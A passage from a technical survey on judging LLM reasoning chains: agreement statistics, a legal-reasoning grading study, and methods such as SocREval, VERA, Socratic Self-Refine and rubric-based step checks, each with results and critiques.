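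### Legal reasoning with 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.14

The same thing happened in a study of legal reasoning. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to assess each case and predict whether the Court had found a violation. The Court's usual test has four steps: whether there was an interference with the right, whether it was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The study compared three prompts. One left the method to the model, one set out the four steps as a legal expert had written them, and one had the model work out the steps from the Court's official guide.

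Three senior law students independently rated the written assessments, with the Court's reasoning for reference. They marked whether each step was present and, if so, how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5. They also scored each assessment for conciseness. The ratings cover 240 steps across 22 cases, some used more than once.

Raina and colleagues report 97% exact agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.14 on whether a step was present. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters. Agreement on an item is the share of rater pairs that gave the same mark. Chance agreement is calculated from the pooled marks of all the raters, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each judge's own pass rate. The students were unanimous on 229 of the 240 steps and split two to one on the other 11, where one of the three pairs agreed. Average agreement is therefore (229 + 11/3) / 240, or 96.9%.

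The published averages imply that only about 13 of the 720 individual marks were "absent". Two marks drawn at random from that pool would match 96.5% of the time, which leaves almost nothing for kappa to credit:

κ = (0.9694 − 0.9645) / (1 − 0.9645) ≈ 0.14.

Raina and colleagues call the low value a known artefact of ratings that cluster at the top of the scale. That explanation is mostly fair but incomplete. If about 13 "absent" marks are spread over 11 disputed steps, the three students can't all have marked the same step absent. The students agreed that the model usually followed the test, but there is no evidence in the data that they could agree on where it hadn't.

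The 1-to-5 ratings show the same pattern. Raina and colleagues measured agreement on these with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, in a version that treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones. The students' scores for comprehensiveness were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha was 0.09. All three still ranked the prompts in the same order, with the expert's steps first and the unguided prompt last, which suggests that averages over many cases can be dependable even if the individual scores are not.

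Three language models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, then graded the same assessments. They matched 96 to 98% of the students' marks for whether a step was present, but a grader that marked every step present would have matched about 98%. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with each other (alpha of 0.41) much more than the students did, but their rank correlations with the students' average were only 0.16 to 0.33. GPT-5.5 had the highest correlation, and its average score was almost the same as the students', though a similar average does not show that a model ranks the assessments correctly.

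Raina and colleagues conclude that the model judges are reliable but not valid, because their ratings share a pattern that differs from the students'. Checking whether the predictions were correct could not have replaced the students' judgements either. Assessments with correct predictions averaged 4.27 for comprehensiveness, and those with wrong ones averaged 4.20. Always predicting a violation would have been right in 77% of cases, as often as the model was with either guided prompt.

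### F1 for finding errors

When the task is to find a mistake, researchers often use a score called F1. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a set of maths solutions in which experts marked the first error, calculate it from two accuracies. One is the share of sound chains that the grader passes in full. The other is the share of faulty chains in which it names the earliest wrong step. F1 is their harmonic mean: for accuracies *a* and *b*,

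F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, passed 97.9% of the sound grade-school solutions and found the error in 43.0% of the faulty ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, is 2 × 97.9 × 43.0 / (97.9 + 43.0), or 59.8. The ordinary average would be about 70, because the harmonic mean stays closer to the lower accuracy. A grader that passed every solution would have an average of 50 but an F1 of zero.

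The formula was still in use in 2026. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) names the mistakes that lower the score. A grader is over-critical when it rejects a sound chain and under-critical when it passes a faulty one. It can also reject a faulty chain but identify the wrong step as the error, which F1 counts as a complete miss.

The choice of average can change which grader looks better. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to very difficult maths problems, averages a grader's accuracies on correct and incorrect work in two ways. Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average, and F1 is the harmonic mean. On one task, GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.4 on balanced accuracy and 29.4 on F1. Those scores imply accuracies of about 97% on one class and 17% on the other, most likely because the model marked nearly everything as correct. On the same task, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B scored higher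 than UniversalPRM-7B, a small process reward model, on balanced accuracy (67.9 to 64.2) but lower on F1 (54.7 to 60.3).

F1 doesn't depend on how many of the test chains are faulty. This makes test sets easier to compare, but it can mislead someone who wants to use the grader. If only 5 in 100 chains were faulty, the Qwen2.5 model would find about two of the errors and reject about two of the 95 sound chains. Its F1 would still be 59.8, though it would raise about one false alarm for every error it found.

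The name F1 also causes confusion. In most of machine learning, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty items that the grader flags). Raina and colleagues use that version to compare the paragraphs the model cited with those the Court cited.

### Why the numbers cannot be compared

The 100 steps from the kappa example show how much the statistics can differ on the same set of verdicts. If the first judge is the human and the second is the grader, the grader passes 91 of the 95 sound steps (95.8%) and fails 1 of the 5 faulty ones (20%).

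| Statistic | Value | What zero would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | the two never agree |
| Somers' D | 0.16 | as many pairs in the wrong order as in the right one |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | no more agreement than chance |
| F1 | 0.33 | every sound step rejected or every faulty step missed |

Somers' D and kappa coincide here only because both judges marked the same number of steps as wrong. A more important difference between the measures is how they score random guessing. A grader that flipped a coin for each step would average zero on both Somers' D and kappa, but its F1 would be about 0.50, well above the 0.33 in the table. If the task were to locate the error in a five-step chain, a grader that picked at random among the five steps and "no error" would have an F1 of about 0.17. An F1 of 0.50 might therefore be no better than guessing on one task but respectable on another.

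Real graders show the same spread across measures. Averaged over the four ROSCOE sets, He and colleagues' best prompt had a Somers' D of 0.58, a Pearson correlation of 0.69 and exact agreement on 52% of scores. When they merged scores of 1 to 4 into one class and kept 5 as the other, exact agreement rose to 80% and Somers' D fell to 0.51, although the grader's output had not changed.

Even two values of Somers' D may not be comparable. On the DROP chains, Golovneva and colleagues report 0.82 for ROSCOE, measured against single types of error, and He and colleagues report 0.22, measured against overall quality. Lee and Hockenmaier describe evaluation practice in this field as "highly inconsistent", and differences between headline numbers from different papers will mostly reflect choices such as which human judgement to measure against. Comparisons are safest within one table, where the chains,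 labels and statistic are the same for every grader. Even there, a gap of a few hundredths on 200 chains may be noise.

### How human disagreement limits the result

Errors in human labels limit how closely an accurate grader can match them. Suppose that 5 of 100 steps are faulty and a grader labels every step correctly, but the human annotator misses two of the faulty steps and marks two sound ones as faulty. Raw agreement is 96% and kappa is only 0.58, even though the annotator's errors account for all four disagreements.

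Errors in human labels have become a practical problem as graders have improved. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined proofs that annotators had marked correct but graders had rejected. When the grader was GPT-5 mini or a stronger model, most of these rejections identified critical errors that the annotators had missed. The benchmark still counted them as grader mistakes. With such labels, a weaker grader that misses the same errors as the annotators can outscore a better one.

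Large training sets have the same weakness. PRM800K is a widely used collection of human labels for the steps of maths solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, estimates that wrong reference answers affect about 20% of those labels.

One way to handle disagreement among human judges is to keep only the solutions they agree on. Zheng and colleagues used up to five experts per solution and discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed on a verdict. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but this filtering probably also removes many of the hardest cases, so a grader's score on the rest may overstate how well it grades.

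Disagreement among human raters limits how well a model judge's scores can correlate with theirs, even for ratings of quality, which may have no correct answer. The court study allows a rough estimate of this limit. If alpha is taken as the reliability of one student's score, averaging three students' scores raises the reliability from 0.09 to 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or about 0.23. A judge that perfectly captured what the students' scores had in common would then have an expected correlation of about √0.23, or 0.48, with their average. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is roughly two thirds of that. This estimate assumes that the students' errors were independent, and an alpha this low is itself uncertain. The warning against replacing people with model judges still stands, but the weak match is partly due to the students' disagreement with each other.

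The fairest test of a grader is whether it agrees with a human rater as closely as another human would. The published account of the ROSCOE sets doesn't report how well the five experts agreed with each other, so readers can't make that comparison. A Somers' D of 0.6 on these sets could be close to the best possible result or well short of it.

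## Socratic prompts for grading a whole chain

The simplest way to grade a reasoning chain with a language model is to show the model the chain and ask for a score. SocREval (He et al., released in 2023 and published in 2024) first has the model solve the problem itself and write a short critique of the chain, then score the whole chain from 1 to 5. It is named after the Socratic method, a way of teaching that uses a series of questions to bring out the weak points in a belief.

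### Chang's strategies and the CRIT template

SocREval's instructions come from a list of ten questioning strategies that Chang (2023) described in *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method*. Chang also considered which of them could help steer a language model.

| Strategy | What the questioner does | Chang's use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | clarifies key terms | part of CRIT |
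| Elenchus | cross-examines a claim for consistency and support | part of CRIT |
| Dialectic | explores opposing views | part of CRIT |
| Maieutics | draws out what someone already knows | part of CRIT |
| Hypothesis elimination | tests a hypothesis against counterexamples | removing weak claims |
| Generalization | draws a principle from examples | improving a template |
| Induction | forms a tentative hypothesis from observations | brainstorming |
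| Recollection | prompts people to remember supposedly innate knowledge | dropped |
| Irony | exposes a pretence of knowledge | dropped |
| Analogy | compares one idea with another | dropped |

Chang dropped irony and analogy because language models might not understand figurative language, and recollection because the models of the time could take in only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once. Neither reason would be strong now. Chang added counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would follow if the circumstances were different.

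CRIT, short for Critical Reading Inquisitive Template, is a series of prompts for judging whether an article makes a good case for its conclusion. In outline, the prompts ask GPT-3 to:

1. State the article's conclusion.
2. List the reasons the article gives for it.
3. Find the evidence for each reason. If the evidence is a claim from another source, CRIT starts again on that source. The model then rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the reason supports the conclusion and how credible its source is.
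4. Think of counterarguments and rate them in the same way.
5. Justify the ratings, once the template has combined them into a final score.
6. Reconsider the arguments in a different setting, such as another decade or continent.

If γᵣ is the rating for support, θᵣ is the rating for credibility and there are *n* reasons and counterarguments in total, the final score is

Γ = (1/*n*) Σ γᵣθᵣ.

The formula leaves the role of counterarguments unclear. Suppose an article gives two reasons, rated 8 and 6 for support and both rated 5 for credibility. Its score is (40 + 30) / 2 = 35. Suppose it also includes a strong objection from a source with a credibility of 9. If the model rates how well the objection supports the article's conclusion, it might give a 1, and the score falls to 79/3, or about 26. But if it rates how convincing the objection is and gives a 9, the score rises to 151/3, or about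 50, even though the objection points to a serious flaw in the article.

Chang tried CRIT on textbook exercises and reading-comprehension samples. Sending the prompts one at a time produced finer detail than sending them together, though it made little difference on multiple-choice questions. Chang left larger experiments for later and did not compare CRIT's scores with human ones, a comparison that He and colleagues later made for reasoning chains.

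### What SocREval adds to the prompt

He and colleagues started from their plain prompt, which shows one worked example and asks whether the response is well justified. They then added instructions inspired by three of the strategies.

**Definition** specifies what to judge by adding one sentence instructing the grader to consider both the explanation and the answer. It does not explain what "well-justified" means or describe the scores between 1 and 5.

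In **Maieutics**, the grader analyzes the chain qualitatively before scoring it. As He and colleagues acknowledge, this resembles chain-of-thought prompting, with the grader writing out its reasoning about the chain.

With the **Dialectic** prompt, the grader first writes its own answer to the question, then takes that answer into account when scoring. Researchers had already used a similar method to grade summaries, with automatically produced "pseudo references" in place of human-written ones.

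The full prompt combines all three. The grader answers the question, critiques the chain in light of its own answer, and then gives a score. The worked example about Janet's ducks therefore contains a separate solution that also reaches 18 dollars, a comment that the original chain is correct and easy to follow, and a score of 5.

He and colleagues left out elenchus because they thought their datasets already contained the information needed to judge each chain, so a grader would not have to look for further evidence. They expected elenchus to matter more for questions that depend on facts they don't supply, such as those in StrategyQA. This reasoning covers only the search for evidence, but Chang's version of elenchus also includes checks for consistency. One is to ask the same question in different words and compare the answers, which needs no outside information and could have been useful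 here.

The three strategies are also less Socratic in SocREval than in Chang's work. Chang used dialectic to look for counterarguments, but SocREval's grader may just write another solution that agrees with the first. In one of Chang's examples, a person corrects GPT-3 over several turns, pointing out, for instance, that nobody can plant a lobster. SocREval uses a single prompt, so nobody challenges the grader if its own answer is wrong.

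### Results with GPT-4

He and colleagues tested the prompts on gpt-4-0613, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, using the four sets of expert-rated chains released with ROSCOE. They also removed each strategy in turn from the full prompt, so the two experiments together cover every combination of the three strategies. The table shows Somers' D between each prompt's scores and the human ratings of overall quality.

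| Prompt | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | Cosmos QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Definition | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Maieutics | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Dialectic | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Definition and maieutics | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Definition and dialectic | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
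| Maieutics and dialectic | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| All three | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The full prompt raised the average from 0.40 to 0.58. The older metrics did worse. ROSCOE without reference solutions averaged 0.26 at best, and ReCEval scored 0.36 on GSM8K, its only available result. Only two of the four datasets, GSM8K and e-SNLI, have human-written solutions. ROSCOE did much better when it could compare against these, scoring 0.81 on GSM8K and 0.43 on e-SNLI. SocREval matched it on GSM8K and beat it on e-SNLI without needing the human solutions.

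Much of the improvement on GSM8K came from chains with wrong answers, which plain GPT-4 overrated. The full prompt greatly reduced this overrating, probably because the grader writes down its own answer first, which makes a different answer in the chain easier to detect.

Exact agreement changed much less than the ranking did. GPT-4 gave the same score as the human raters 48% of the time with the plain prompt and 52% with the full one. But its average error fell from 0.91 to 0.68 points, so it made fewer large mistakes. On the simpler question of whether a chain deserves a 5 or a lower score, agreement rose from 69% to 80%.

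The wording of the full prompt made little difference. He and colleagues rephrased it five times, and the six versions averaged 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.01. They got the same figures with six different worked examples for each dataset. All the versions kept the same three instructions, so this test supports the choice of instructions more than their wording.

The full prompt cost less than 2.1 times as much as the plain one at the prices of the time. He et al. contrast this with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over many answers and can cost about 40 times as much. Running the plain prompt twice and averaging the scores would have been a closer comparison, since it would cost about the same as SocREval.

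They also checked which kinds of error the scores reflected. The correlation with missing steps rose from 0.31 to 0.52, averaged over the four datasets. The best ROSCOE scores were still far better at detecting redundant steps, at 0.69 compared with 0.34 for SocREval. This is partly because SocREval gives each chain only one overall score, while ROSCOE has separate scores for different faults.

### What the grader wrote

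Plain GPT-4 gave the reasoning chain about Peter's cinema visits a 5, although human raters gave it a 2. With the dialectic prompt, GPT-4 first worked out that Peter could afford only three visits and then gave the chain a 2, which is how the method should work.

On another problem, GPT-4 invented an error when given the maieutic prompt. Mike plays ping-pong for 40 minutes, scoring 4 points in the first half and 25% more in the second. The chain calculates 4 × 1.25 = 5, adds 4 and 5, and correctly answers 9. Human raters and plain GPT-4 both gave the chain a score of 5. With the maieutic prompt, GPT-4 wrote that the chain was wrong to say that 25% more than 4 is 5, because the figure should be 5, and gave the chain a 2 for this. Asking for a critique may encourage a grader to find errors that aren't there.

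The dialectic prompt also failed on this problem. GPT-4 solved it by the same steps as the chain, got an answer of 9, and gave the chain a score of 1. It wrote nothing between its own answer and the score, so we can't tell why it scored the chain that way.

He and colleagues present a third problem as a success for the full prompt. Blake runs back and forth along a 100-yard football field 15 times. Kelly does it once, then runs to the 40-yard line and back 34 times. How much farther does the winner run? Blake covers 3,000 yards and Kelly 200 + 2,720 = 2,920, so the answer is 80. The chain leaves out the return trips and Kelly's first run, which gives 1,500 − 1,360 = 140.

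Human raters gave the chain a 2 and plain GPT-4 gave it a 5. With the dialectic prompt, GPT-4 made essentially the same mistakes in its own answer, also got 140, and gave the chain a 4. With the maieutic prompt, it identified Kelly's return trips but still gave a 4. Only the full prompt produced a 2, matching the human score, but GPT-4's reasons were partly wrong. Its own answer was 280 because it left out Kelly's first run, and in its critique it described the chain's calculation of Kelly's distance as correct. Somers' D uses only the scores, so it counts this as a success.

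A correct critique can also come with a wrong score. Human raters gave the chain about a team's 22 games a 1. GPT-4 with the full prompt identified the mistake but gave the chain a 3, which counts as a failure.

### How much of the gain is real

He and colleagues report very small p-values for all their correlations, but these only show that each correlation is above zero, not that one prompt is better than another. A single value of Somers' D on 150 to 210 chains has a standard error of roughly 0.05 to 0.07. The gains of 0.25 on GSM8K and 0.34 on e-SNLI are therefore too large to dismiss as noise, but the gains of 0.07 on DROP and 0.03 on Cosmos QA could easily be chance. The consistency across rewordings of the prompt doesn't rule out chance, because every version graded the same chains.

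The improvement in the average is therefore probably real for these chains and this version of GPT-4, but about 86% of it comes from two of the four datasets.

GPT-4 may also have seen some of the questions in training. He and colleagues argue that this would have left less room for their prompt to improve on the plain one. But a memorised solution could be especially useful to a grader that has to write its own answer first, so memorisation might have increased the gain on GSM8K.

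### Where the gain comes from

The experiments cover all eight combinations, so comparing the four prompts that include a strategy with the four that don't gives an estimate of what it contributes. On average, maieutics adds 0.08 to Somers' D, dialectic 0.07 and definition 0.02. He and colleagues found that maieutics helped most when used alone, while removing dialectic from the full prompt did the most harm. They suggested that the strategies interact in complex ways. Given the small datasets, the simpler explanation is that maieutics and dialectic are about equally useful overall.

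Dialectic and maieutics help with different tasks, though. Dialectic adds 0.19 on GSM8K and only 0.04 on e-SNLI, while maieutics adds 0.04 on GSM8K and 0.23 on e-SNLI. Neither adds more than about 0.03 on the other two datasets. The difference between GSM8K and e-SNLI makes sense, since an arithmetic problem has one correct answer, and a grader that has worked it out can spot a chain that gets it wrong. In e-SNLI, the answer is only whether one sentence supports another. Knowing it doesn't help much in judging the quality of the explanation, so the grader needs to examine what the chain says.

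Given a human-written solution, ROSCOE reached 0.81 on GSM8K even though it relies on much simpler comparisons. This also suggests that a grader mostly needs a reference solution on these problems, and GPT-4 could usually write one for itself.

It is unclear how much of the GSM8K result reflects the grading of reasoning. Human raters marked down chains with wrong answers, so a program that only checked the final answer would also agree with them fairly well. The comparison included neither such a program nor a prompt with a generic instruction to think step by step. Without these controls, the evidence supports having the grader solve the problem and critique the chain, but it doesn't show that Socratic questioning adds anything beyond those two steps.

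For a new task, He and colleagues recommend trying each strategy separately and combining the ones that help. Finding out which ones help requires human ratings for that task, which removes some of the convenience of not needing human-written references.

### Tests with newer graders

No direct replication appears to have compared the plain and full prompts on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with SocREval. It uses the same four datasets to compare SocREval with G-Eval, a general grading method whose prompt lists the evaluation steps. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation with the human scores, so its figures are not comparable with the Somers' D values above.

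| Grader | Prompt | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | Cosmos QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | G-Eval | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | SocREval | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | G-Eval | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SocREval | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | G-Eval | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | SocREval | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

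SocREval did better on every dataset with the first two graders, and the difference was again largest on e-SNLI. With GPT-4o mini, it did much worse on GSM8K and DROP.

Those two low results look more like a technical fault than poor judgement. Sheng and colleagues also averaged the five possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. With this weighted average, GPT-4o mini with SocREval reached 0.65 on GSM8K and 0.56 on DROP, ahead of G-Eval on both. Drawing a single score at random from the same probabilities would add noise, but not this much. On GSM8K, the mean squared error was 4.10 for the single score and 1.61 for the weighted average. Random draws would explain that gap only if the probabilities had an average variance of about 2.5, and even equal probabilities for all five scores would give a variance of only 2. A mistake in reading the scores from the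 model's output seems more likely. GPT-4o mini's published Cosmos QA figures are also identical for the single score and the weighted average under both prompts, which suggests a copying error.

The study is a weak test of the Socratic steps themselves. The SocREval prompt contained a worked example and the G-Eval prompt did not, so the example may account for part of the difference. The SocREval prompt also asked for an answer and a critique, but ended by telling the grader to give only a score. A model that followed this last instruction would have skipped the two steps that seem to matter most. The DeepSeek model, which reasons before it responds, referred to its "own response" in at least one later exchange, but it is unclear how often the other models wrote one.

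Sheng and colleagues were mainly interested in how far to trust a single score. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses chains with known human scores to work out how wide a range around the grader's score must be to include the human score about 90% of the time. Using Qwen2.5-72B with SocREval and the method they generally preferred, they found that the range averaged 1.55 points on e-SNLI and 2.88 on Cosmos QA. The scale from 1 to 5 is only 4 points wide, so a single score gives little information about an individual Cosmos QA chain.

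### Tests on reasoning about code

All of these tests used chains written by models of the GPT-3 generation. In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested SocREval on newer models' reasoning about code. They used four datasets in which experts had marked each chain as correct or incorrect. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chains for the first two datasets, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. GPT-4 graded the chains in every dataset except the second, where they used GPT-4.1 because the texts were too long for GPT-4.

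| Task | Chains | SocREval | Plain prompt | VERA | VERA without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions | 230 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Fixing reported software problems | 111 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Summarising code | 139 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Finding bugs | 252 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

These are values of Somers' D. SocREval's 0.14 on the first task means that it scored the correct chain higher in about 57% of pairs of one correct and one incorrect chain, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two categories instead of five scores doesn't explain the drop, because SocREval still had a Somers' D of 0.51 on the original datasets when He and colleagues reduced the scores to two categories.

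SocREval did better than the plain prompt on all four tasks, but Li and colleagues ran the plain prompt on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. The comparison therefore can't show whether the Socratic instructions helped.

One failure involves a function that should return a list of "silenced" arguments, with no explanation of what "silenced" means. The chain treated an argument as silenced if its value was False, which was a guess because False may simply be the default value. GPT-4's own answer used the same definition, and because the two answers matched, GPT-4 gave the chain a 5. Li and colleagues call this self-generated reference bias. In the cases they attributed to this bias, 97% of the grading errors were incorrect chains that received high scores. They relied on GPT-5.2 to diagnose the errors, but people who checked 65 diagnoses, sampled across all the graders in the study, agreed with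 61.

The football problem shows that this can happen in arithmetic too. The grader's own answer helps only if the grader is unlikely to make the same mistake as the chain. GPT-4 was much stronger than the models that wrote the ROSCOE chains, so it was often right where they were wrong. That advantage shrinks, and may disappear, when the model that wrote the chain is as capable as the grader. He and colleagues left open whether GPT-4 could grade its own reasoning chains.

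VERA, proposed by Li and colleagues, lets the grader search the web to check technical claims, then lowers the score if the task is ambiguous and the chain ignores this. It doesn't ask for a separate answer. In one example, a chain tries to reset Python's logging system by first calling a function that, according to the official documentation, should be used only when a program is about to close. SocREval gave the chain a 4, while VERA found this restriction in the documentation and gave the chain 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

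VERA had the highest correlation on all four tasks even though it ran on GPT-4o mini, and removing the search lowered its results on every one. He and colleagues thought their datasets didn't need the part of elenchus that involves looking for outside evidence. They were probably right about word problems and short passages, where the grader is given all the facts, but many claims about software can't be checked from the text alone.

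## Checking steps with separate questions

SocREval's grader works in one pass, with no separate check on whether its critique fits the chain. Another approach is to ask separate questions about the chain, collect the answers independently and compare them. This is closer to elenchus, the Socratic cross-examination that SocREval left out. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for recording the reasons behind an AI agent's commitments, classifies elenchus as deductive refutation. It also pairs each form of argument with critical questions that the argument must withstand.

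Telling a judge to reflect doesn't guarantee that it will examine the steps. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) sorted the written reasoning of judge models by approach. Some models solved the problem themselves, while others traced the steps of the solution they were judging. In one case, GPT-5.4 solved the problem itself, then judged a solution complete and correct even though the researchers had shuffled its steps. It called the presentation "not ideal". The sorting is approximate because a language model did it, and its labels matched the human labels in 73 of 100 cases.

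### How Socratic Self-Refine works

Researchers at Salesforce and Rutgers University built a method around separate questions. In *SSR* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), short for Socratic Self-Refine, a model first answers a problem in the usual way. It then goes through the following routine, normally three times:

1. The model splits its chain into sub-questions, each paired with the sub-answer that the chain gave.
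2. It answers each sub-question again several times. It sees the original problem and the earlier sub-questions and sub-answers, but not the sub-answer under test.
3. It compares the new answers with the old one, which gives a confidence score for each step.
4. It takes the step with the lowest score, adopts the most common new answer and rewrites the whole chain with that correction in view.

If *a*ₜ is the chain's answer to sub-question *t*, and the model answers that sub-question *M* more times, the confidence is

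*c*ₜ = (number of new answers equal to *a*ₜ) / *M*.

Four matches out of five would give a score of 0.8. In practice, the models didn't reliably answer with only a mathematical expression, so a program could not check for exact matches. Shi and colleagues instead have the model rate how well the answers match from 0 to 5, showing it only the answers, not the question.

Their example gives the equations *x* + *y* = 13 and *xy* = 24 and asks for the distance from (*x*, *y*) to the origin. The chain tries to factor *x*² − 13*x* + 24 using −3 and −8, which sum to −11, not −13. Three new attempts give three different factorisations, one of which repeats the original mistake. The disagreement is a useful warning, but a majority vote could not fix this step, because the expression has no whole-number factors. The problem can be solved without factoring, since *x*² + *y*² = 13² − 2 × 24 = 121, which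 gives a distance of 11.

### Questions for the cinema problem

The faulty cinema chain begins by saying that Peter spends 7 × 2 = 14 dollars on popcorn. Whether a separate question exposes this error depends on the wording:

| Question | New answer | Chain's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 7 × 2? | 14 | 14 | match |
| What do one ticket and one popcorn cost? | 14 | 14 | match |
| How much does Peter spend on popcorn? | 7 per visit, or 21 in all | 14 | mismatch |

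Only the question about popcorn spending works, because it keeps the chain's label but leaves out its number. A model that reads only the problem has no reason to answer 14. The later steps should mostly pass, since SSR treats earlier sub-answers as correct. Step 1, which contains the native error, would then get the lowest score.

A model splitting the chain might well generate the question about one ticket and one popcorn instead. That would correct the label without flagging the error, and the conflict would appear only at the end, where dividing 42 by 14 gives three visits but the chain has four. The grader would detect an error but attribute it to the wrong step.

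Cross-examination can also work when the grader doesn't know the right answer. Suppose the question is how many portions of popcorn Peter buys. Step 1 implies two, because 14 / 7 = 2. The final answer implies four, because Peter goes four times and always buys popcorn. Both numbers follow from the chain and the problem, so the chain must contain an error. SSR checks each sub-answer only against new answers to the same sub-question, so it doesn't make this kind of comparison.

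If Peter had 28 dollars, the chain would be a lucky guess. The popcorn question wouldn't reveal this, because two visits would cost him 14 dollars in popcorn. To detect the guess, someone would have to ask where the 2 came from.

### Better answers or better grading

Shi and colleagues mainly report how often models reach the right final answer, and the table gives these percentages for GPT-5 mini. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and zebra puzzles are logic puzzles solved by elimination. In Self-Refine, the model critiques its whole chain and revises it. In Debate, two copies of the model revise their answers after reading each other's. The version of SSR in the table checks the overall plan once, then uses the step questions only when a critique of the whole chain finds no mistake.

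| Task | Problems | First attempt | Self-Refine | Debate | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 681 | 83.0 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 92.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 50.7 | 63.3 | 63.7 | 69.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 37.0 | 53.7 | 53.3 | 62.0 |
| Zebra puzzles | 100 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 91.2 | 88.0 |
| Small sudokus | 100 | 42.4 | 63.6 | 90.4 | 94.8 |

SSR's advantage was smaller with both a weaker and a stronger model. On GPT-4.1 nano, Debate beat every version of SSR on three of the five tasks. On 915 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions, SSR raised GPT-5's accuracy from 28.0% to 29.6%, a gain of about 15 questions. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 35.6% on questions with numerical answers but fell from 25.4% to 23.1% on the rest, perhaps because it is harder to tell whether two non-numerical answers agree.

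None of these figures measures grading. A model may get more answers right simply because it has more chances to reconsider, even if it often picks the wrong step to repair.

Shi and colleagues also tested SSR as a grader in an appendix, with less favourable results. They collected 100 chains for each AIME problem and 10 for each logic puzzle, then compared SSR's confidence scores with those of a plain judge that read the whole chain. SSR had a consistently lower AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong chain scores lower than a randomly chosen correct one. SSR found many more of the wrong chains than the plain judge, especially on the puzzles, but its scores were noisier.

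Some of this noise probably comes from the number of questions. If re-answering them raised false doubts about 5% of sound steps, a sound chain of ten steps would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. One false alarm could lower the whole chain's score if the weakest step sets it. But SSR still did not outperform the plain judge on most measures when Shi and colleagues averaged over the steps.

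They attribute the better final answers to the two checks complementing each other. In their account, the plain judge is usually right when it flags an error but misses many, the step questions catch some of those, and the model can often ignore a bad correction when it rewrites the chain. This is plausible, but the tests only score whole chains. Even on ProcessBench, they did not check whether the step SSR rated weakest was the one the experts had marked.

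### Checklists and rubrics

A grader can also answer yes-or-no questions about a chain without solving any part of it again. Some checklists are general, such as the one in *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025), which has separate prompts for mathematical correctness, logical soundness, facts and units. For most of these, the model goes through the solution step by step, answering "False" as soon as it finds a fault and "True" if it finds none. *Co-FactChecker* (2026) has questions for each step, such as whether the step contradicts a published fact-checking article, and others for the whole chain, such as whether the chain covers all the article's key steps. This checklist needs the article as a reference solution.

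Other checklists cover a single problem. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had GPT-5 solve each training problem several times and sorted the attempts by whether the answer was right. GPT-5 then compared the two groups and wrote a rubric of at most eight lines. One of their problems gives *x* + 1/*y* = 3 and *y* + 1/*x* = 4, and asks for *xy* + 1/(*xy*). The rubric contains:

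- three expected steps: multiply the equations to get 12, expand the product to *xy* + 2 + 1/(*xy*), and subtract 2 to get 10
- one pitfall: leaving out the 2 when expanding
- one bonus: finding the value without solving for *x* or *y*
- a check that the final answer is 10.

A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, reads the solution and decides whether each item applies. It also gives the number of the step each item concerns, so that training can reward or penalise that step alone. Xie and colleagues wanted to target individual steps because a single score treats good and bad steps alike. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, a judge model rated 18.2% of steps as wrong in solutions with right answers, and 49.9% as right in solutions with wrong answers.

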